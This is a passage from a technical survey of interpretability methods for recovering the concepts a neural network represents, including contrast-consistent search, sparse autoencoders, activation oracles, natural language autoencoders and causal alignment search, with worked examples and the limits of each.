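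3. Train a linear probe p, which turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model other than truth to be this consistent.

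Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards certain answers, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. Putting wrong answers at the start of the prompt reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the labels and kept the better one. They note that conjunctions could in principle settle this without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other is false, so "A and B" is false, and the group it falls into is the false one. This would break the symmetry between AND and OR, but only for someone who already knows that "and" means AND.

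### Any property will do

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss is not specific to truth. A probe can minimize it by detecting any yes-or-no property of questions, such as containing the letter k. If a question has the property, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and if it doesn't, the probe gives the reverse. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value.

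They also prove that, for a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 alike, we can turn any probe into one for any other property without changing the loss. We do this by replacing p with 1 − p for exactly the questions on which the two properties disagree. The first term becomes [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]², the same as before.

These proofs show only that such probes exist as functions. A linear probe might be unable to express most of them, and training might still favour probes that track truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds in practice. They asked a 70-billion-parameter language model whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other label-free methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In many of the 50 runs of CCS, the probe distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

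In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In another, Alice's worked examples gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies but were still accurate on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even these probes can be interpreted in more than one way. In the film experiment, a probe might track Alice's opinion, or only whether the word in her opinion matches the last word of the prompt. They also found that CCS makes similar predictions to principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without testing for consistency. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever feature is most prominent.

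A supporter of CCS could reply that a model has only a few features that behave like truth, so we could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be roughly as consistent as the truth. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, better consistency tests won't be enough. A list would still be useful, but someone would need background knowledge to choose from it.

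### Later attempts

CCS can find features other than truth, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes this the goal by searching for all the directions that separate the two versions of a question. This is a sensible use of the method because it no longer requires a unique answer.

Labels don't always isolate truth either. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements with known truth values. Probes on layers 4 to 10 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but on negated statements they almost always ranked the false ones above the true ones. One explanation is that the early layers represent whether Paris goes with France. A probe relying on that would score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Probes on the middle layers didn't have this problem.

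Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's own predictions to label a whole dataset. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that scores highly on

α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two. The first part favours labels that follow a single concept the model has learned. The second penalises labels that break simple rules, such as "two different answers can't both be true". On common misconceptions and school mathematics, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. When the task was to tell from two blog posts which one a man had written, the method was 80% accurate, compared with 60% for people.

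The same researchers also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because the model had no information about this criterion. The method needs no labels for the examples, but its successes rely on prior concepts. The prompts contained phrases such as "I think this claim is true" and "more helpful and harmless", and the model had learned from human text how people use these words.

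Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods on harder data. When they added a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution usually reduced accuracy by less than 2 points, probably because tense is less prominent to the model. On politicians' claims, almost every method labelled the speaker's political leaning more accurately than the truth of the claim, even when the prompt was about truth. Most methods' confidence was also about as high on political values as on arithmetic.

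No method was reliable on any of the three difficulties they studied: prominent distractions, unbalanced data and questions without a definite answer. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results against.

### Assumptions that make recovery possible

The disentanglement theorem depends on the two programs producing exactly the same pictures. If we know more about how the data arose, we can sometimes tell the programs apart.

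Suppose we know which season each picture was taken in. Tree height has a variance of 1 all year, while brightness has a variance of 1 in winter and 4 in summer. The covariance of a and b is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, so it is 0 in winter and (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in summer. This means a and b are not independent in summer. If we assume that the true factors are independent within each season, we can rule out a and b as the true factors.

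The season is an auxiliary variable. It changes how height and brightness vary but doesn't label either one. Research on independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, has made precise when such a variable helps. Locatello and colleagues note that classical linear ICA can identify sources that aren't normally distributed, but that sources generally can't be identified from nonlinear mixtures. Aapo Hyvärinen and colleagues showed that they can be identified even from nonlinear mixtures if the sources' distributions change enough with time or another auxiliary variable. The order and scale of the sources remain undetermined, so we would recover two separate factors without learning that one of them is height.

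The task a network learns can also restrict its representation. In 2020 Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved a result for networks whose last step computes

P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the last hidden layer's vector for the input and g(y) is a learned vector for each possible output. Fix one output y₀. Then

log [P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second network with vectors f′ and g′ makes exactly the same predictions, the left side is the same for both. If the vectors have d dimensions, then d outputs whose differences from y₀ point in independent directions give us d equations, which we can write as M f(x) = M′ f′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = M⁻¹M′ f′(x), so the two representations differ only by a linear map.

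Any property that a weighted sum can read from one network can then be read from the other in the same way. Individual units needn't correspond, because the linear map can mix them. The result also requires more outputs than dimensions. A network that distinguishes only cats from dogs has one independent difference between outputs, so if its last layer has 128 units, the theorem leaves most of that layer undetermined. A language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens is much more likely to meet this requirement, though two trained models rarely make identical predictions.

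### Translation without a dictionary

If two models organise texts in nearly the same way, we may be able to match their representations without knowing which vectors come from the same text. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues used a method called vec2vec to do this for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

Researchers trained a translator from model A's vectors to model B's, using different texts for each model. The training objective rewards translated vectors that another network can't distinguish from B's real ones. It also rewards recovering the original vector after translating it to B and back, and preserving the similarities between vectors. For some pairs of models, the translated vector had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with B's own vector for the same text, where 1 means the same direction. In the best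 cases, the translations were accurate enough to match thousands of shuffled vectors correctly.

This is better evidence of shared structure than most of the work on model convergence, because nobody supplied the pairs. The method still assumes that the two arrangements are similar and have few symmetries. If all texts were evenly spaced around a circle, like the twelve hues, many wrong translations would satisfy all three parts of the objective. We can also use the method to learn what A's vectors mean only if we already understand B's.

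Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2023) studied a harder case, motivated by whale communication. They asked when we could translate a language without paired translations and without assuming that its speakers discuss the same things we do or use similar grammar. Their theory assumes that the correct translator is in a known set of candidates and that we can judge which translations are plausible, so we can rule out wrong translators when they eventually produce nonsense.

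A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose every wrong translator gets at least one text in ten wrong, and half of these mistakes are recognisable as nonsense. Each text then has at least a 5% chance of exposing a given wrong translator, so the probability that m texts all fail to expose it is at most 0.95ᵐ. With a trillion candidates, about 630 texts are enough to expose all the wrong ones with 99% probability. Squaring the number of candidates less than doubles the number of texts we need.

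Goldwasser and colleagues proved bounds for two simple models of language and tested them on artificial data. Errors were rarer when the language was more complex and when its speakers had more in common with us. This is encouraging for interpreting large networks, whose states are complex. But judging plausibility takes a large body of prior knowledge, and it can't rule out a wrong translator whose output always makes sense. For example, a translator that swaps "left" and "right" throughout might go undetected for a long time.

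### Equations without units

Meaning can be recovered more precisely from classifiers that base their decisions on a formula. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) starts from the fact that such a classifier may compute a transformed version of its formula. For example, a classifier could test whether a point is inside a circle by comparing g = x² + y² with a threshold, or by comparing f = (x² + y²)³ with the cube of that threshold. Either number determines the other, so f and g carry the same information.

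Wetzel groups all such functions into an equivalence class. Two functions f and g belong together if f = φ(g) for some invertible φ. By the chain rule,

∇f = φ′(g) ∇g,

so their gradients lie along the same line at every point. At (1, 2), for example, the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of f is (150, 300), which has the same direction. Wetzel measures the gradients of the trained network and searches through short formulas for one whose gradients match.

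The equivalence class is a good example of harmless relabelling. We can't tell whether the network computes x² + y² or its cube, but both divide the points into the same circles. Wetzel's test requires the gradients to point the same way, so it would separate g from −g, although his definition treats them as equivalent because each determines the other. The method assumes smooth functions on a connected region of data, and he notes that images and categories may violate this. Someone also has to choose which operations the formulas may contain.

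Wetzel acknowledges that his method doesn't supply the context that gives an equation its meaning. For example, the formula x² + y² could describe a distance from a mast or the energy in a pair of oscillating springs. To decide between them, we need to know what x and y measure.

### Wrong concepts that obey every rule

Some prior knowledge seems unavoidable, but giving a network a correct rule may not be enough to produce the right concepts. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense note, the network may learn a reasoning shortcut instead.

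Suppose a network reads a handwritten digit from each of two pictures, and a fixed rule adds its two readings. We train it only on the totals, without labelling the digits. The training pairs are 0 and 6, 4 and 6, 2 and 8, and 4 and 8, with totals of 6, 10, 10 and 12. One way to get every total right is to read the digits correctly, but another is:

| Digit in the picture | Network's reading |
|---|---|
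| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 |

The totals are then 1 + 5 = 6, 5 + 5 = 10, 3 + 7 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12. In general, we can add any whole number t from 0 to 5 to the readings of 0, 2 and 4, and subtract t from the readings of 6 and 8. That gives six sets of readings, of which five are wrong. If we write the four totals as a knowledge base, as the logical framework does with labelled datasets, all six sets are models of it.

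Given a new pair, pictures of 0 and 2, the network in the table would wrongly give 1 + 3 = 4. Adding one training example, a pair of 0s with a total of 0, prevents this because it requires 2t = 0, which leaves only the correct reading. So a rule and the right examples can sometimes recover concepts that nobody labelled.

But that conclusion assumes that the network reads each picture separately. If it sees both pictures at once, it can report "0" and the total whenever the total is 9 or less, and "9" and the total minus 9 otherwise. It would then get every total right, but we could learn almost nothing about the individual digits from its readings. Testing the totals on new pairs would never reveal this. We would have to check the readings or restrict the architecture.

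### How labels return

Some methods avoid assumptions about how a network stores a concept but rely on labels to define it. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) defines a property as the set of inputs that have it. A group of neurons denotes the property if a second network, the observer model, can identify those inputs from the group's activations with performance above some threshold.

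Allen trained a network to choose which piece to move in about 634,000 chess positions from expert games. He then trained observer models to predict from its activations whether White had more valuable pieces, was in check, or still had enough pieces to win. He computed these three labels from the positions and did not give them to the chess network.

Allen concludes that a linear observer could predict with high accuracy whether White had an advantage in pieces. It was 77% accurate, but White had this advantage in 76% of positions, so always answering "yes" would have done almost as well. That would also have matched the linear observer's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.86. More complex observers reached 81% accuracy, which is better evidence that the activations contain the information. It is weak evidence about what the network represents, since the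 observers may have worked out the answer from other facts about the board.

The definition also lets the same neurons denote many properties at once, with a separate threshold for each. Allen's approach can therefore test the concepts we think of, if we can label them. If the network had organised its positions by something chess players have no word for, none of the three observers would have revealed it.

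### What a decisive test would require

To test whether a method works without prior concepts, we also have to keep those concepts from the people using it. One team could design artificial worlds, train networks on them and replace every name with an arbitrary code. A second team would receive only the weights and unlabelled inputs. It would have to state which properties the networks' states represent, give a rule for computing each property from an input, and specify which relabellings it considers harmless. It would also have to choose its settings and its best run before seeing any answers, because the methods in the disentanglement study failed at this step.

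The first team would then change one factor at a time in each world and check whether the states changed as the second team had predicted. It should also include several kinds of trap:

- **Twin worlds.** The first team tosses a coin to decide whether a world uses z₁ and z₂ or a and b. The pictures are equally likely either way, so the second team should report that it can't tell. If it identified the right pair in clearly more than half of many such cases, it must have had information from somewhere else.
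- **Distractions.** Some inputs contain a prominent but irrelevant feature, like "Banana" and "Shed", or the opinions of a character who is often wrong.
- **Shortcuts.** Some networks get every output right using the wrong intermediate concepts.
- **Untrained copies.** The method shouldn't find learned concepts in networks with random weights.

In half of the twin worlds, the second team would also learn the season of each picture, and brightness would vary more in summer. The theory predicts that the team should then be able to identify the factors. A method that identified them in these worlds and reported the ambiguity in the others would pass a much harder test than any benchmark with a single right answer.

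The second team would still have codes instead of names, so the first team could release correct labels one at a time and count how many the second team needs to name everything. If the method has already found a distinction with two sides, one label should be enough to show which side is which. A probe that starts with nothing might need hundreds of labels, and the difference would measure how much the method had recovered without labels.

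## How far do the theories reach in large networks?

Most of the networks we have looked at so far were small, and many did only one thing. The networks people most want to interpret have billions of weights and do thousands of things. Researchers have tried logical rules, causal models and plain English descriptions on increasingly large networks. These attempts differ in how much of the network's behaviour they cover and how much the researchers had to know beforehand.

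### Rules for one layer at a time

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez described image classifiers by building an M-of-N rule for each unit. Their main test network recognised handwritten digits and had four layers, which is tiny by current standards.

1. Choose a cut-off for the unit, so that knowing whether the unit is above it tells us as much as possible about the network's final answer.
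2. Choose a cut-off for each of the unit's inputs, so that it tells us as much as possible about the unit. If an input has a negative weight, the condition is that it falls below its cut-off.
3. Rank the conditions by the size of their weights. For every N, take the first N conditions and try every value of M.
4. Keep the rule with the lowest value of E + βC.

E is the share of test pictures on which the rule and the unit disagree. C measures the number of conditions in the rule when it is written out using only "and" and "or", on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. A 3-of-4 rule becomes four alternatives with three conditions each, or 12 conditions. A 5-of-13 rule becomes 1,287 alternatives and 6,435 conditions. A larger β favours shorter rules. For one first-layer unit in a network that classified pictures of clothing, replacing a 5-of-13 rule with a 3-of-4 rule raised the error by about 70%,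 and replacing it with a single condition raised the error to about five times the original.

The digit network's output layer was easy to describe, with rules that were right 99.6% of the time. A small complexity penalty cut C from 0.7 to 0.06, and the rules were still right 98.7% of the time. The hidden layers were much harder to describe. In two versions of the network, second-layer rules of medium complexity were wrong about 6% of the time. The third layer was harder still in the versions trained in the usual way, probably because many of its inputs each contribute a little. Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that rules may never work as a general explanation of hidden units, although they admit that a more thorough search might find better ones.

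The method needs very little background knowledge, but we learn little from it about what the network's units mean. For example, a typical output rule would classify a picture as a 7 if at least two of three hidden units are on, but we don't know what those units stand for. The researchers also measured each layer's error separately, using the network's real activations as inputs. If we stacked the rules to get from pixels to digits, the errors would build up.

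The rules also matched the network less well on unusual inputs. The researchers made 1,000 adversarial pictures that the digit network misclassified, and a version with rules in place of its output layer classified 376 of them correctly. The rules therefore agreed with the network on at most 62% of these pictures, though using rules this way may help make networks more robust.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) improves on earlier work by using the units of sparse autoencoders, called features, rather than raw neurons as the conditions in its rules. It extracts rules for the attention layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The simplest are skip-gram rules, which link two features that needn't be next to each other in the text. For example, "acorns" might become more likely when "oak" appears earlier in the sentence and "dropped" is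 at the current position. Such rules approximated several attention heads well, especially in early layers. But how meaningful a rule is still depends on how meaningful its features are.

### A yes-or-no question about prices

Researchers have applied causal models to larger networks, one task at a time. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave Alpaca two limits and a price, such as "between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars" and "3.50 dollars", and told it to say yes only if the price was within the limits. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

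In the original search, researchers had to guess how many dimensions each variable takes up. For a state with 1,024 dimensions, they might have to run the search 1,024 times to be sure. Wu and colleagues changed the search so that it learns this number. After the rotation, each coordinate gets a weight close to 1 if it lies between two adjustable boundaries and close to 0 otherwise. Training moves the boundaries and gradually sharpens them until every weight is 0 or 1. In successful runs, a variable took up only 5–10% of the state.

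They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| What the intermediate variables record | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

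Alpaca therefore seems to check the price against each limit. The alignments also worked on new cases. Wu and colleagues fitted one with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51, and the IIA stayed at about 0.95. It fell only to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". Even on questions Alpaca got wrong, the highest IIA was 0.71, which suggests it was using the same procedure and narrowly missing the answer.

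A control search used a network of the same design with random weights. The best alignment scored 69%, about as much as always giving the most common answer. A state could also be found that made this network output "dog" and "give". But the score fell to 0% in every test on new cases, which distinguished the real alignment from the accidental one.

This is good evidence about a very small part of what Alpaca does. The researchers had to write the four algorithms by hand, and they knew the right answer to every question. They also kept the limits between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. Later alignment work has also used narrow tasks, such as Sutter and colleagues' test of who was given a coin. To cover a chatbot's behaviour in this way, someone would have to think of an algorithm for each thing it can do.

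### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because nobody has to propose an algorithm or a concept in advance. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard definition. The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector h, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

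‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the entries of h. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises activity in h. For example, let λ be 0.05. Two units with a value of 1 each and a rebuilding error of 0.10 cost 0.10 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20. Ten units with a value of 0.5 each and an error of only 0.02 cost 0.02 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.27, so training prefers the shorter description. Each unit of h adds its own fixed direction to x̂, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

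However, this objective isn't defined in terms of concepts, and the result depends on how many units we allow. Suppose that x = (1, 1), and that the autoencoder has units for three directions, east, north and north-east. We can rebuild x from east and north, with a value of 1 each, or from north-east alone, with a value of 1.41. The penalty is lower for north-east alone. If the autoencoder had only the first two units, it would have to use both. Similarly, a large autoencoder might have one unit for oaks, while a smaller one combines a unit for trees with a unit for acorns, and both can be correct descriptions of the vectors.

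### Labelling the features

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of units, so researchers use a language model to label them. The language model reads the passages in which a unit is most active and writes a short description, such as "mentions of trees". Researchers then test the description on new text. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini received only the description and had to sort 20 new examples into ten in which the neuron was active and ten in which it was inactive. Average accuracy over 100 neurons was 0.866 for a transformer designed so that few neurons are active at once, and 0.565 for a small ordinary transformer. Guessing would give 0.5.

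A high score means the label predicts when the unit is active, but "oaks" and "acorns" get the same score if every text in the sample that mentions one also mentions the other. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a label may fail when the data change.

Labels also tend to describe a unit at its most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when labels were tested only on random passages, without the passages that activate the unit most, though the learned features still did better than the baselines. It also found that interpretability was consistent across autoencoders of different sizes. So we can't use label scores to determine which size gives the right features, and the scores don't support the idea that there is one true set of features.

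### The same scores from random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the labels reflect anything a network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They then had a language model label 100 units from each autoencoder.

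Heap and colleagues took their main score from a test called fuzzing. A judge sees passages in which some words are marked, and uses the label to decide whether the marked words are the ones that activated the unit. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in many layers, but in the smaller models the random versions scored lower. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

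This probably happens because random weights still pass on information about the words, which is also why a probe could sort film reviews using a random copy of BERT. An autoencoder can therefore find a unit for the word "acorn", and that unit can get an accurate label, even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activated each unit. In the random networks, units usually responded to one or a few words. In the trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if those layers had more abstract features. A comparison with random weights is therefore still useful, but we have to compare the content of the labels as well as their scores.

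The background knowledge here comes from the language model that writes the labels. That model can name only distinctions it can recognise and put into words. It can label many units, but the labels describe when a unit is active, not what the network does with that activity.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Labelling works on one unit at a time. In LatentQA, by contrast, one language model takes another's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models, or "oracles", on a wider range of tasks, including yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around an activation. In one demonstration, an oracle read the activations of a model trained to give hints about the word "tree" without ever saying it, and identified both the aim of the game and the secret word.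 The team found that more varied training data consistently improved the answers, even on tasks unlike those used in training.

An oracle could reach an answer like this by reporting what the target model has computed, by working out the input text from the activations and answering from that, or by using its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments designed to separate these possibilities, using two models with about 8 billion parameters.

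Li and colleagues began with factual questions that earlier studies had used, such as which currency a country has. With one model, a describer trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly from the activations, and the same kind of model given only the text also answered 64% correctly. With the other model, the describer answered 61% correctly and the text-only model answered 68%. Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations, and a model that read only this reconstruction did nearly as well as the describer on most of the questions. So success on these questions doesn't show that a describer has reported anything from the activations except the text.

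They then taught a target model facts that the describer couldn't know. They invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, the describer got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When they made up the attributes too, the describer got all six wrong every time.

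Also training the describer on the invented world raised its average accuracy to 24%. But it averaged 27% when given the activations of a target that had never been trained on that world, so it was evidently answering from what it had learned in its own training. The activations of the target that had been trained on that world may also have contained little to report, since a linear probe on them averaged only 25%. The study used small models and older describers, so later ones might do better, but its results are a strong reason not to trust an answer just because it is fluent.

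*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) accepts that reconstructing the text makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes training on better conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions. It suggests that the largest gains will come from a better training task.

### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Šekrst and Geld describe in detail, have a different training task. One copy of the target model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short English description. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

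1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. For three Claude models the score was about 0.6 to 0.8, in a single layer of each.

Without labels, the score can't determine what the words mean, because it would be the same if both copies swapped "oak" and "piano" throughout. Training prevents such swaps by starting both copies on summaries of text that Claude wrote, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The connection between words and activations therefore begins with background knowledge, in the form of these summaries.

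Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description is enough to identify an activation, not that the description is true. They think its truth needs a separate test, and Anthropic's researchers ran some. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the verbaliser's description included a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference to steer Claude. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is decent evidence for one claim in one description, but most descriptions are never tested this way.

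Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much these descriptions help with auditing. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age, native language or historical period, with 32 phrasings of the question. For almost every phrasing, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This partly answers Li and colleagues, because descriptions that only repeated the text wouldn't have helped. But the information was still about the text, and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

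The descriptions did worse at explaining behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the mistake, and asked a judge to determine the same thing from the description. The judge's accuracy rose early in training and then stopped improving, whatever changes they made to the method. They suggest the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

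They also found that longer training improved the reconstructions but made the descriptions less useful for identifying the historical period or a method for solving a mathematics problem. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point, because the training score improved while the descriptions became less useful. Rewarding true claims at the end of training reduced the number of false ones, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

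According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a describer works on lightly retrained versions of its target with little loss of accuracy, so it doesn't have to be trained again after every update. In principle, it can describe any activation in the layer it reads. But running it on every token of a long conversation takes too much compute, and researchers can check only a few of its claims.

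### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid using a second model to write descriptions. They take words from the target model's own output. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an internal state would change what the model says, now or later in the text. For layer ℓ, they average this effect over a thousand prompts:

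J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the state in layer ℓ and h_final is the state in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the state, on average, leads the model to output.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. Just before it answered, "soccer" scored highly. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Swapping "France" for "China" also changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the answer that fitted the new word 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps involving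 countries worked best, and those involving numbers worked worst.

These swaps test role directly, as causal theories require, and they start from words whose meaning we already know. But when the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the change affected only some of its answers. It named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, yet when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. So the lens direction can't be the only part of the model's state that carries the information that the passage is in Spanish.

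Gurnee and colleagues define a state's J-space component as the part they can build from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. They also removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly fell, but accuracy on questions requiring several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero when they did this over a wide range of layers. So the lens covers a small but important part of the model's processing.

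The method is also limited by the vocabulary. It has directions only for single tokens, although many concepts take several, and if a model uses a concept that has no word, the lens can at best list words near it. There are more directions than dimensions, so a state can be broken down into words in more than one way unless we add a rule, such as preferring the fewest words. The readings in about the first third of the layers are also mostly noise.

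### Concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games. They developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from it and chose positions to illustrate each one. They showed these positions to four top grandmasters, who all improved at solving them.

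This is the most direct evidence that people can learn new concepts from a network's internal states. It also suggests a way around the vocabulary problem, since examples can convey a concept that nobody has named. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but could learn.

However, four people is a very small sample, and finding better solutions doesn't prove that the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's own concept. They might have learned a simpler idea that gives the right move in the same positions, just as "contains a body of water" fitted all four mountain pictures. To tell which they learned, we would need to test them on positions where the two ideas lead to different moves.

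Chess also provides an unusual amount of background knowledge. The researchers knew what every input and output of AlphaZero stood for and what counted as winning, and the grandmasters had spent years learning to see patterns on a board. A language model has no board and no final score, so it would be much harder to choose examples of an unnamed concept or to tell whether anyone had learned it. Even for chess, the study covers only the concepts the researchers selected, not everything AlphaZero uses to choose a move.
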